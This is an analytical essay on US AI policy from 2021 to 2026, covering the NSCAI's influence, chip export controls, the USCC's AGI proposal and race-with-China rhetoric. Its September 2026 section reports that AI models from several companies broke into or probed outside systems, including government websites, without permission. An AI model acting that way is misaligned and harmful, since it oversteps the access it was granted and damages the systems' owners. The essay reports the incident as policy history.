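In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former senior adviser to the commerce secretary, proposed another commission, this time on the risks of AI. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wanted members of Congress, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts to serve on it together and produce a first report within six months. She listed four questions for them:

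- what the federal government's role should be, and what abilities it needs to build
- what developers and users of AI should be responsible for, and how to enforce it
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information about risks
- which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China

She still wanted America to keep its lead, but none of her questions was about how to win a race. She also wanted Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies without waiting for the commission.

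Baird's precedents for the panel she wants were the commission that reconsidered the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, the 9/11 Commission, and a task force on information sharing that the Markle Foundation set up in 2002, when she ran the foundation. She didn't cite Gaither or Rumsfeld. Her three precedents dealt mainly with how to reorganize the government, a question that the government's own records and employees could help answer. They are good precedents for her panel, but they don't show that it could judge how close China is to AGI. By Baird's account, members of the commission on the intelligence agencies urged more attention to terrorism years before most Americans understood the danger, but their advice didn't prevent the attacks of September 11.

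Her timetable was probably too optimistic. She hoped the work would be ready for the new Congress by spring, but Congress would first have to create the commission and choose its members. The Rumsfeld Commission also had six months, counted from its first meeting, which took place more than a year after Congress passed the law creating it.

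## What did the government adopt from the 2021 report?

By January 2025, when Joe Biden left office, Congress had paid for new chip factories, the Pentagon had reorganized its AI offices, and the Commerce Department had cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The NSCAI had recommended similar steps in all three cases, but its influence is clear only in some of the Pentagon's changes. Congress held back much of the research money the commissioners wanted and never created their academy for government technologists. In their main speeches of 2021 and 2022, officials treated China as the chief rival and sometimes talked about winning, but they didn't say a win would be permanent and didn't mention AGI.

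### How many recommendations became law?

The best-known measure of the commission's success doesn't cover the 2021 report. NSCAI counted 19 of its recommendations in the defense law that Congress approved in December 2020, and Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) repeated the figure. The final report, the commission's best known, came out in March 2021, so the 19 must come from earlier papers such as NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, which included draft legislation a year earlier.

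The number also grew when others repeated it. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, cited Wired as saying that "over 190 laws" that year contained the commission's recommendations. That figure isn't in Wired's article, and it can't be right, because the defense law that Biden signed on December 27, 2021, was only the 81st law of the year.

The record is less complete for the final report. Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik got nearly a dozen amendments based on the commission's advice into the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2022 defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) lists the AI provisions in the signed law. Several resemble the commission's proposals,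 including performance measures for military AI, simpler contracts with AI companies, and technology courses for generals and senior civilians.

Section 247 of the same law came closest to an official count of adopted recommendations. It required the secretary of defense to tell Congress whether the Pentagon would carry out each of the commission's recommendations, with either a plan or a reason for refusing. The answers went to the defense committees, and nobody seems to have compiled them into a public tally.

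Scorecards for other advisory groups show that implementation rates depend heavily on what counts as implemented. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study cyber defense, made 82 recommendations. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, found that the government had fully implemented about 35 percent of them, or 86 percent if those "nearing implementation" or "on track" are included. The Future of Defense Task Force, a House group, reviewed its own 55 recommendations in its *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) and found 25 percent fully or nearly done and 87 percent at least started. The NSCAI's 19 have no such grades, so they could be anywhere from just started to fully implemented.

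FDD had put full implementation at 48 percent a year earlier, so progress can also reverse. A commission that measures implementation only once before it closes will miss any later decline.

### What the commissioners didn't get

| What the NSCAI asked for | What had happened by January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Perhaps $35 billion to revive chip manufacturing | $39 billion in grants, plus a tax credit |
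| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 | Congress authorized bigger science budgets but held back much of the money |
| A Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President | No council |
| A Digital Service Academy | No academy |
| Easier visas and green cards for skilled workers | No major new law, but the administration eased some rules |

The academy is the most important recommendation the government didn't adopt, because it was meant to fix the shortage of skilled people, which worried Eric Schmidt and Robert Work more than money did. In the 2021 defense law, Congress instead told the government's personnel office to set up job categories for software and data specialists, which makes them easier to hire but doesn't train more of them.

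Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, had more or less predicted this. After the final report, he told Defense Daily that the commissioners would spend their last six months on "low-hanging fruit" and hoped the White House and Congress would take up the "big moves". An annual defense bill is better suited to small changes to the Pentagon than to a new national academy, which needs land, teachers, decades of funding and support from several committees.

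Proposals to restrain AI also moved slowly. In November 2021, Congress was considering two of them for the defense bill, according to Wired. The first called for a senior official in each security agency and military service to work full time on responsible AI, and the second called for formal reviews of the risks to Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Neither is in Stanford HAI's list of AI provisions in the final law. A year later, Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's work when advising agencies on their use of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*. The commission's influence on that provision is certain because the law names it, though an instruction to "consider" its work is weak.

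### Why a match isn't proof

A law that resembles one of the commission's recommendations may have resulted from it, or the commissioners may have recommended something that officials were going to do anyway. In his letter in the final report, the NSCAI director thanked government departments for lending the commission civilian and military staff, and congressional aides for working closely with it. An idea could start in a Pentagon office, reach the commission through an officer on loan, and return to the Pentagon as a recommendation from the 15 commissioners.

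The State Department told Congress in June 2019, before the commission had published anything, that it planned to create a cyberspace bureau. A former spokesperson for the commission nevertheless told The Batch that the department formed the bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns.

It is also hard to tell how much of Langevin and Stefanik's AI legislation depended on the commission. They created it in 2018 and later sponsored its recommendations, as Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* records. They clearly wanted laws on AI before the commission existed. The commission gave them finished text and a bipartisan endorsement, which probably helped them pass more legislation, but some of it might have passed anyway.

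Stronger evidence of the commission's influence would be that officials copied its wording, adopted a proposal nobody else had made, or dropped another plan in favor of the commission's. The three largest cases differ considerably in how well they meet these tests.

### Chip factories

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $39 billion in grants for chip manufacturing, a 25 percent tax credit for investment in factories, and $13 billion for research and related programs, according to the industry's lobby group, SIA (2024). The NSCAI had also wanted a tax credit, so the act closely matches its proposal.

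The order of events is less flattering to the commission. Senators from both parties introduced a CHIPS for America Act in June 2020. That December, Congress put the grant program into the defense law, but without any money. By March 2021 the commissioners were therefore urging Congress to pay for a program that was already on the books. (They had also recommended support for chips before the final report, so they may have helped the earlier bill a little.)

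As the chip shortage got worse, carmakers stopped production lines because they lacked cheap, ordinary chips, which have almost nothing to do with AI. This gave legislators a reason for the subsidies that any voter could understand. Chipmakers also lobbied for the subsidies. Congress would probably have passed them without the NSCAI, though the commissioners may have won over some members who were more concerned about China than about car production.

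Congress's treatment of the research money supports this. The same act authorized much larger science budgets, but agencies can't spend authorized money until Congress appropriates it. In March 2024, Congress left the largest part of the act unfunded and cut the budgets of important science agencies, according to a policy paper in The Republic of Agora (2024). That same week, China announced a 10 percent increase in public research spending. If Congress had acted because of the commissioners' argument about AI, research funding should have fared at least as well as funding for the factories, because research mattered more to that argument.

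### The Pentagon's AI offices

The Pentagon set up a Joint AI Center in 2018 to speed up military use of AI. The commissioners wanted its director to report to the department's leadership, and Congress required this in the December 2020 law. (Wired says the director would report to the deputy secretary of defense, while MeriTalk says the secretary.) The commission had supplied legal text, and Stefanik said in March 2021 that she was proud of the work she and Langevin had done to put many of its recommendations into that law. This is strong evidence of the commission's influence, although the change was modest.

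In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would merge the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the commissioners had worked to strengthen, with its data office and a team of software specialists. The new Chief Digital and AI Office was fully running by June 2022. Its head reported to the deputy secretary, which preserved the direct reporting line to senior leadership, but the center no longer existed as a separate body. Pentagon leaders had their own reason for the merger, since several of their offices were doing overlapping work on data, software and AI.

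The armed forces were also already working on AI before the commission reported. In July 2021 Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, said that his department had more than 600 AI efforts in progress, "significantly more than just a year ago", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The commission's report was then four months old, so few of them can have started because of it.

Commissioners and officials often worked as allies. In April 2021, Work and the Joint AI Center's director, Michael Groen, gave a news conference together, where Work repeated the commission's warning about China (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). That warning would have helped a director who wanted more money and authority for his center, so it is hard to say who was influencing whom.

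### Chips and the machines that make them

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the detailed companion to the main chapters, focused its export control advice on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. An older kind, immersion lithography, can also make quite advanced chips. The *Blueprint* recommended that America, the Netherlands and Japan refuse nearly all licenses to sell either kind to China.

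The commissioners recommended much milder controls on the chips themselves. They warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" could seriously harm American companies. Under their proposal, sellers of the best AI chips would only have to certify that Chinese buyers wouldn't use them for human rights abuses, and report their sales every quarter. In a draft order for the President, the commissioners wrote that controls should slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

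The Biden administration went much further on October 7, 2022, with new export controls on high-end chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rules "the most expansive export control action in decades".

| | NSCAI, March 2021 | Biden administration, autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Sales to China continue, with promises about their use | Sales to China need a license, which officials would normally refuse |
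| Chipmaking machines | Restrictions agreed with the Netherlands and Japan | American restrictions first, agreement with allies afterwards |
| Aim | Stay two generations ahead in chips | "as large of a lead as possible" |

The row on AI chips shows that the government and the commissioners disagreed about what kind of controls to use. Allen (2023), a specialist in AI and defense at CSIS, wrote that the October rules reversed nearly three decades of policy, partly because they applied regardless of who was buying a chip or what for. The commissioners had recommended the older type of controls for AI chips, though they admitted that such controls wouldn't stop a determined buyer.

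Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had announced the new aim three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said America had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in important technologies. "That is not the strategic environment we are in today", he said, and for advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He was describing old government policy, but the NSCAI had also asked for a two-generation lead 18 months before his speech.

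The commission's proposal on chipmaking machines was closer to what happened, but it wasn't entirely new. The Trump administration had pressed the Dutch in 2019 to stop ASML from selling an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese chipmaker, and the Dutch government let the export license lapse. Van Gerven pointed out in the trade magazine Bits & Chips, a week after the NSCAI's report, that what the commission added was immersion lithography.

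The commissioners also gave good advice about allies, which the administration followed late. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Washington reached an understanding with both governments in early 2023. It had a reason for not securing their agreement first, since waiting would have given Chinese companies more time to buy. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) discusses that trade-off.

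Several other causes had nothing to do with the commission:

- Intelligence agencies had warned for years that American technology was helping China build weapons and surveillance systems, according to Swanson and Wong (2022) of the *New York Times*.
- After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, America and its allies restricted technology sales to Russia. Sullivan said that the Russians had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that export controls could be "a new strategic asset".
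- In August 2022, China held large military exercises around Taiwan. An official told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that they weren't the reason for the controls, but that "steps that were well under way became all the more urgent".

The war in Ukraine was probably the main reason the administration changed its view of what export controls were for. The NSCAI had seen them as a way to slow a competitor at little cost to American companies. Sullivan now also described them as a way to "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their armies.

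### The people who carried the ideas

Jason Matheny is the clearest link between the commission and the October rules. A commissioner and former director of CSET, he joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. Wired's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a breakfast in 2022 at which Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, a White House colleague, met Alan Estevez, who had just taken charge of export controls at the Commerce Department. Estevez said he began hearing from White House officials shortly after he arrived.

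By the time the rules came out, Matheny had left to run RAND. Several former officials gave much of the credit to the bureaucratic skill and determination of Chhabra, who had never been on the commission.

CSET's role makes the commission's influence even harder to isolate. The NSCAI cited a January 2021 paper by Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, for its technical points about lithography. Three months later, Khan also went to work at the White House. CSET's ideas therefore reached the government through both the commissioners' report and the people who had worked on them. Khan and Matheny would still have known the same things about ASML without the report. But serving on the commission gave Matheny a credential that senators still mentioned when they introduced him at a Senate Armed Services Committee panel in April 2023, a year and a half after the commission closed.

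Schmidt kept the commission going more directly by announcing the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) four days after it closed in October 2021. SCSP is a private organization with Bajraktari as chief executive and Work on the board. Schmidt modeled it on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller set up in 1956 and Henry Kissinger ran. Rockefeller's project called for a military buildup after Sputnik. SCSP's panels cover defense, intelligence, the economy and society. Its first big report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, said that Americans needed "a new unity of purpose".

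The project inherited the commission's access to powerful people. Austin and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, both spoke at the NSCAI's Global Emerging Technology Summit in July 2021 (for Blinken, see U.S. Department of State, *Secretary Blinken delivers remarks*, 2021). SCSP held a summit with nearly the same name the next year, and Sullivan chose it for his speech on chips. He began by congratulating the staff on their report and recalling his earlier talk to the NSCAI. In 2023 Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, told the summit he was "always impressed" by the project's work (*Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks*, 2023).

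Sullivan's speech at the conference doesn't show that its hosts wrote the policy, and what he announced was tougher than what they had proposed as commissioners. But Schmidt now had a permanent organization in Washington through which to make the same argument, and because it was private, the open-government laws that had forced the NSCAI to publish its records didn't apply to it.

### What officials said about the race

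Officials openly called China the main rival. Austin told the commission's 2021 summit that "China is our pacing challenge", according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'* (2021). Sullivan said in his chip speech that America faced "a competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership".

Austin and Sullivan were vaguer about whether anyone could win. Austin promised to "compete to win", but also to do it "the right way", with AI that the armed forces could switch off if it misbehaved. Sullivan preferred to talk about leading. He wanted the largest possible lead, which was a more demanding aim than the NSCAI's and had an even less clear end point.

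Sullivan also did not publicly describe victory as lasting and decisive. He came closest in October 2022, when he called the 2020s "a decisive decade for shaping the terms of competition", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2022). That suggests the next few years would matter a great deal, but that the competition would continue. After he left office, he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's plan had been to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry so that it didn't turn into a conflict.

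Sullivan didn't mention AGI in his chip speech. He named three groups of technologies that would matter most in the coming decade: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. AI was one item within computing, alongside chips and quantum systems. He mentioned the Manhattan Project, two years before the USCC did, but only to point out that Congress was spending more on chips than the bomb had cost. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks after the speech. In the podcast, Sullivan did discuss "very powerful artificial intelligence", and said he thought careful diplomacy between the two countries could survive its arrival.

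## What became of the AGI Manhattan Project proposal?

Congress never created the program that the USCC proposed in November 2024. No member appears to have introduced a bill for it, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon gave AI supplies a DX rating. In November 2025, Donald Trump launched a program that he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research. The USCC's members turned to quantum computers, export controls, data and Chinese open-weight models. Members of Congress came to use the race with China mainly as an argument against regulating AI. That argument came under strain in September 2026, when two of the leading American companies said they would slow down.

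### No bill and no rating

The government did much more on other recommendations from the same report. The commission's online list, USCC's *Recommendations*, begins with the AGI program, followed by a proposal to end the duty exemption for imported packages worth less than $800. Trump ended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for other countries' goods in August, and Congress repealed it, effective 2027, in that summer's tax law. The commission also recommended limits on American investment in Chinese technology and oversight of Chinese involvement in biotechnology, and Congress included measures on both in the fiscal 2026 defense law.

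Legislators had been working on all three subjects before the commission reported, so it deserves little of the credit. The AGI program did not advance partly because, unlike the other proposals, it didn't match a bill that already had sponsors. To write one, somebody in Congress would have had to choose an agency, a budget and a test of success, none of which the commission had supplied.

The companies also turned out not to need the money. In January 2025, two months after the proposal, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centers over four years. Flynn (2026), testifying to a Senate committee for a lobby group with 80 member companies, said that by June 2026 those companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States.

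As for the DX rating, the Pentagon would have trouble hiding one for long, because it would appear on orders to thousands of companies.

### What the government did instead

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The title sounds like the USCC's proposal, and the introduction compares the contest to the space race, a comparison the NSCAI had rejected in 2021. But the plan's goal is for America to have the largest AI industry rather than to build AGI. The White House wanted the largest industry so that American companies would set the world's standards and the country would get the economic and military benefits.

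Most of the plan's 90 or so actions remove obstacles for companies or find them customers. The White House told agencies to cut regulations, speed up permits for data centers and help sell American AI to allies. It also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which a government trying to acquire AGI for itself would be unlikely to do.

Two items in the plan come a little closer to the 2024 proposal. The White House wanted the Pentagon to negotiate agreements that would give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This would work somewhat like a priority rating, but only in an emergency and for the military instead of AI companies. The plan also had a Commerce Department office test the most advanced models for national security risks, a precaution the USCC had not proposed.

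On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one system, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one scientific problem in a field such as nuclear energy, biotechnology or new materials.

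In some ways this is closer to the original Manhattan Project than the USCC's plan was, since it has a lead agency, deadlines and something to demonstrate. But its goal is faster science, not AGI, and it depends on Congress for money, because a president can't create new funding by executive order. The commission may also have had little influence on the comparison. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which the Manhattan Project built, and its secretary, Chris Wright, had been describing AI as a second Manhattan Project since early 2025.

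In the defense law for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is to study how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop, what rival countries are doing about it, and how the Pentagon should adopt it and limit the risks. Its report is due at the end of January 2027.

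The steering committee cannot buy chips. Congress created it to gather information, which is roughly what Jacob Stokes had advised the USCC to do about Chinese military AI.

### Where the proposal's defenders went

The program failed even though its supporters kept their influence. Trump picked Jacob Helberg for a senior State Department job in December 2024, a few weeks after the report came out, and the Senate confirmed him as under secretary for economic affairs in October 2025. Two months later Helberg launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that agreed to cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips and computing for AI. An official could support this cooperation simply because China is a rival, without having any opinion about AGI.

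Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the AGI proposal to Axios, stayed on the USCC and by July 2026 were its chair and vice chair. They led the commission when its members agreed on their 2026 report.

### The 2025 report: export controls and quantum computers

In November 2025 the commissioners put a different idea first. They asked Congress to consider merging the export control and sanctions offices, now spread across the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments, into one agency with its own access to intelligence. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports how Commissioner Leland Miller explained the choice. He told reporters that the agencies had been working separately, and that national security measures should be more than something officials add to a trade negotiation.

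USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes public proposals on biotechnology, chips, quantum computing, industrial finance and drones, but not the AGI program. One recommendation on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition" appears only in a classified annex, so outsiders can't rule out that it concerns AGI. But a secret recommendation could not rally public support for a national program, which the 2024 proposal tried to do.

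The commissioners had shifted their strongest race language to quantum computing. They wanted a national goal called "Quantum First", under which America would lead by 2030 in using quantum computers for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. They wrote that whoever led in quantum computing and AI would gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting", and that being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences".

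The commissioners had a better argument for quantum computing than for AGI. Much of the encryption that protects banks, governments and armies relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. The first country to build one could read its rivals' messages, including those it had intercepted and stored years earlier. "Irreversible" is a fair description of that loss of secrecy, because nobody can make the stored messages secret again. The word is less fair for future messages, because governments can switch to encryption that quantum computers aren't expected to break. The commissioners also asked for money to help with that switch.

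The commissioners also reasoned about China much as Kuiken had reasoned about AGI. They presumed that China was "actively racing" to build a code-breaking quantum computer and was probably hiding its most advanced work, though this time they labeled this a presumption. They also gave a date and named the uses they cared about, but described the money they wanted only as "significant funding".

The 2025 proposal closest in form to the Manhattan Project was for a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run. The commissioners wanted it to be able to switch quickly between different unmanned aircraft and boats. The Army used the same arrangement during World War II for its plutonium plant at Hanford, which the chemical company DuPont operated.

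### The 2026 report: data and Chinese models

By 2026 the USCC's own researchers were describing China's aims differently from Helberg, who had said China was racing toward AGI. *Two Loops*, a USCC working paper from March 2026, repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI and contrasts it with China's term, "general AI". The researchers wrote that the Chinese term is about development goals, such as making factories more productive, and about fitting models to particular industries. In a later press release, the USCC said the two countries had "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won".

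If that is right, an American government that raced to AGI would mostly be racing by itself. The contrast is probably too simple, because the founder of DeepSeek and some other Chinese executives want to build AGI. A working paper also carries less weight than a report that all 12 commissioners approve. Still, the commission's researchers, strikingly, reused the definition from the 2024 proposal to explain what Chinese policy was not about.

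The commissioners went to China that July. "We went to test our analysis against the ground truth", Schriver said in USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). They met Chinese officials, think tanks and companies. But Kuiken said they couldn't get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies, and called this "itself a data point".

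The companies' refusals to meet the commissioners are evidence about access more than about AI. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, explained in an article by the Chinese news site Guancha that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Letting executives speak frankly to its members would therefore be risky and bring little benefit, he said. A company would have turned the commissioners away whether it had a secret AGI project or simply feared American sanctions.

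In August Kuiken told Reuters, according to the same article, that the commission's most important recommendation was for Congress to write a national data strategy. In a paper the commission had just published on the subject, its researchers argued that American AI companies had mostly used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting factory, vehicle and business data that nobody can copy from a website. Such data is especially useful for training robots.

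This is the best available clue to why the man who proposed the AGI program had stopped putting it first. He still thought America could lose its lead, but he now thought the danger came from China's factories and data exchanges. This doesn't mean he had given up on AGI, since companies short of training data would want more data whatever they were building.

The 2026 report came out on November 18. Neither its chapter titles nor Radio Free Asia's summary of the recommendations mentions an AGI program, so if there is one among the 30, the commissioners gave it little prominence. Their main proposals on AI were:

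- **Chinese open-weight models.** Anyone using them for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and a permit that expires. Companies would also have to disclose more about where their models came from.
- **Chip exports.** Sellers of advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sales didn't use up manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging that American companies needed.
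- **Data.** An "American Data Initiative" would coordinate the government's data. Data brokers would need people's consent to sell personal information, and couldn't send sensitive data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction even with consent.

These are mostly restrictions, and most would protect something America already has. The first is also an AI safety rule that would require outside testing before use, which the commissioners had not proposed for an American AGI.

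The House of Representatives was moving in the same direction. In a joint report that month, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, used Chinese models because of their price, easy customization and performance close to the best. The committee chairmen compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove. They wrote that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used stolen work to close the gap. But the race they described was one that companies were already running, and their first group of recommendations called for building an American open-weight alternative that customers would choose.

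In November, China proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced AI models, according to the summary of a bulletin listed in USCC's *Research*. This could change how Americans read China's intentions, because Chinese companies have been giving away their best models, which was good evidence that they weren't in a secret race to AGI. If the government stops them, that evidence will be weaker, although the government might also want the rules in order to make foreign customers pay.

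### The race as an argument against rules

The race with China was a much more useful argument for opponents of AI regulation than for supporters of an AGI program. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large tax bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters warned America would lose the AI race to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many of those senators talk about the race themselves, so the vote shows that the argument can lose badly to other concerns, in this case children's safety and the rights of states.

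Opponents of regulation then tried other ways to limit it. *AI've Got a Plan* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) records a subcommittee hearing on the Action Plan held on September 10, 2025. The same day, Ted Cruz, the full committee's chair, introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. In December, after Congress again failed to block state laws, Trump signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries and required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court.

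A Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026 had the words "American Dominance" in its title. Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, said that no contest mattered more than beating China in AI, and that the country that leads "will set the terms of the world's economy", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Flynn promised the senators a list of what was needed to ensure that America "wins the global AI race". Neither argument depended on AGI. A race without a definite finish is more convenient for someone who opposes a rule, because there is never a time when it would be safe to slow down.

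According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, industry witnesses at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 had already made some kinds of regulation seem anti-American.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security. He argues that giving up safety rules to win makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that going faster makes the country safer overall.

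On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He concludes that a few months' lead does not justify giving up permanent safety. An opponent could answer that a country can lose such a short lead by pausing. Both arguments have some merit, so much depends on how much delay a particular rule would cause.

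In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public American ones. If the government required a two-week safety review before each major American release, that lead would fall to 79 days. Later models would also come out two weeks late, but the delays wouldn't add up, because developers could keep training the next model during the review. Chinese companies that learn from American models would also have to wait. A pause in training would do much more harm, shrinking the lead by up to a day for every day it lasted. People who say that "regulation" would lose the race rarely distinguish between a review and a pause.

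Abiri's evidence that rules needn't slow companies comes partly from companies that say clear rules make their work easier, and largely from research on environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That supports the modest claim that well-designed rules can cost companies little. He goes further when he writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Both carmakers benefited from such standards, but they also had substantial government help, and the car industry changes more slowly than AI.

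His third point is the strongest. Whether or not China is racing, criminals and hostile governments can use powerful models that companies release without checks, so moving faster also helps the people America is worried about.

### September 2026

In September 2026, some of the companies with the most to gain from a race asked to slow it down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the month began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. In OpenAI's case, these systems included American and Australian government websites.

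Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called in an essay for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators access from inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead two of their main competitors, endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

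The pause was real but doesn't seem to have changed the industry's direction for long. By December, people could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Four customers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over the pledges, claiming that competitors who agree to slow down are breaking antitrust law. Whether or not they win, voluntary restraint is awkward because a company that slows down alone may lose customers, and companies that slow down together may end up in court. A law would avoid both problems.

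On September 19 Trump, who had dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month, announced an "AI Force" and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI, and presented it alongside an executive order on superintelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

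This was a large change in ten days for a president who had called the warnings a hoax, but it was still self-regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators meanwhile blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills by a fast-track procedure. That procedure normally requires every senator's consent, so the episode doesn't show how a full vote would go.

Other legislators wanted to stop the race altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. In November, the magazine *Reason* described the bill as outlawing superintelligent AI and systems that show certain warning signs, and pausing advanced AI development. The USCC's definition of AGI was close to what most people mean by superintelligence, so the bill would ban roughly what the commissioners had asked Congress to fund. It hasn't become law either,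 and Casar has said he would start in the next Congress with a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

### Slogans and policy

Officials in late 2026 often spoke as if they believed all four claims about the race, but their laws, orders and budgets reflect only some of them.

| Claim | What officials say | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| China is America's main rival in AI | Leaders of both parties say so regularly | Export controls, investment limits, an inquiry into Chinese models |
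| The contest can be won | The White House called its plan *Winning the Race* | Faster permits, fewer rules and help with exports, but no test for having won |
| Winning would be lasting and decisive | Banks and the USCC's members come close | No major program that depends on it |
| The prize is AGI, and government should race to acquire it | Officials discuss superintelligence, but rarely as something the government should own | A Pentagon study committee and a voluntary safety accord |

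Only the first claim clearly guides policy. The second is mostly a slogan for an industrial policy that Republicans would probably have favored anyway, since they like faster permits and lighter regulation in most industries. The slogan does have practical effects when officials use it to challenge state laws.

Few officials seem to act on the belief that whoever gets ahead in AI will stay ahead for good. If Trump and Congress believed this, Trump would have had trouble justifying his decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, and Congress would have had equal trouble leaving the outcome to private companies that could pause whenever they chose, as OpenAI did.

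By the autumn of 2026, both the White House and members of Congress were treating superintelligence as a real possibility, which was unusual when the USCC made its proposal. But they expected companies to build it, and they were arguing about how to supervise those companies or whether to stop them. The Pentagon's steering committee could reopen the question of a government program in January, because Congress told the committee to look at what China is doing about AGI.

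## Do officials act as if losing would justify war?

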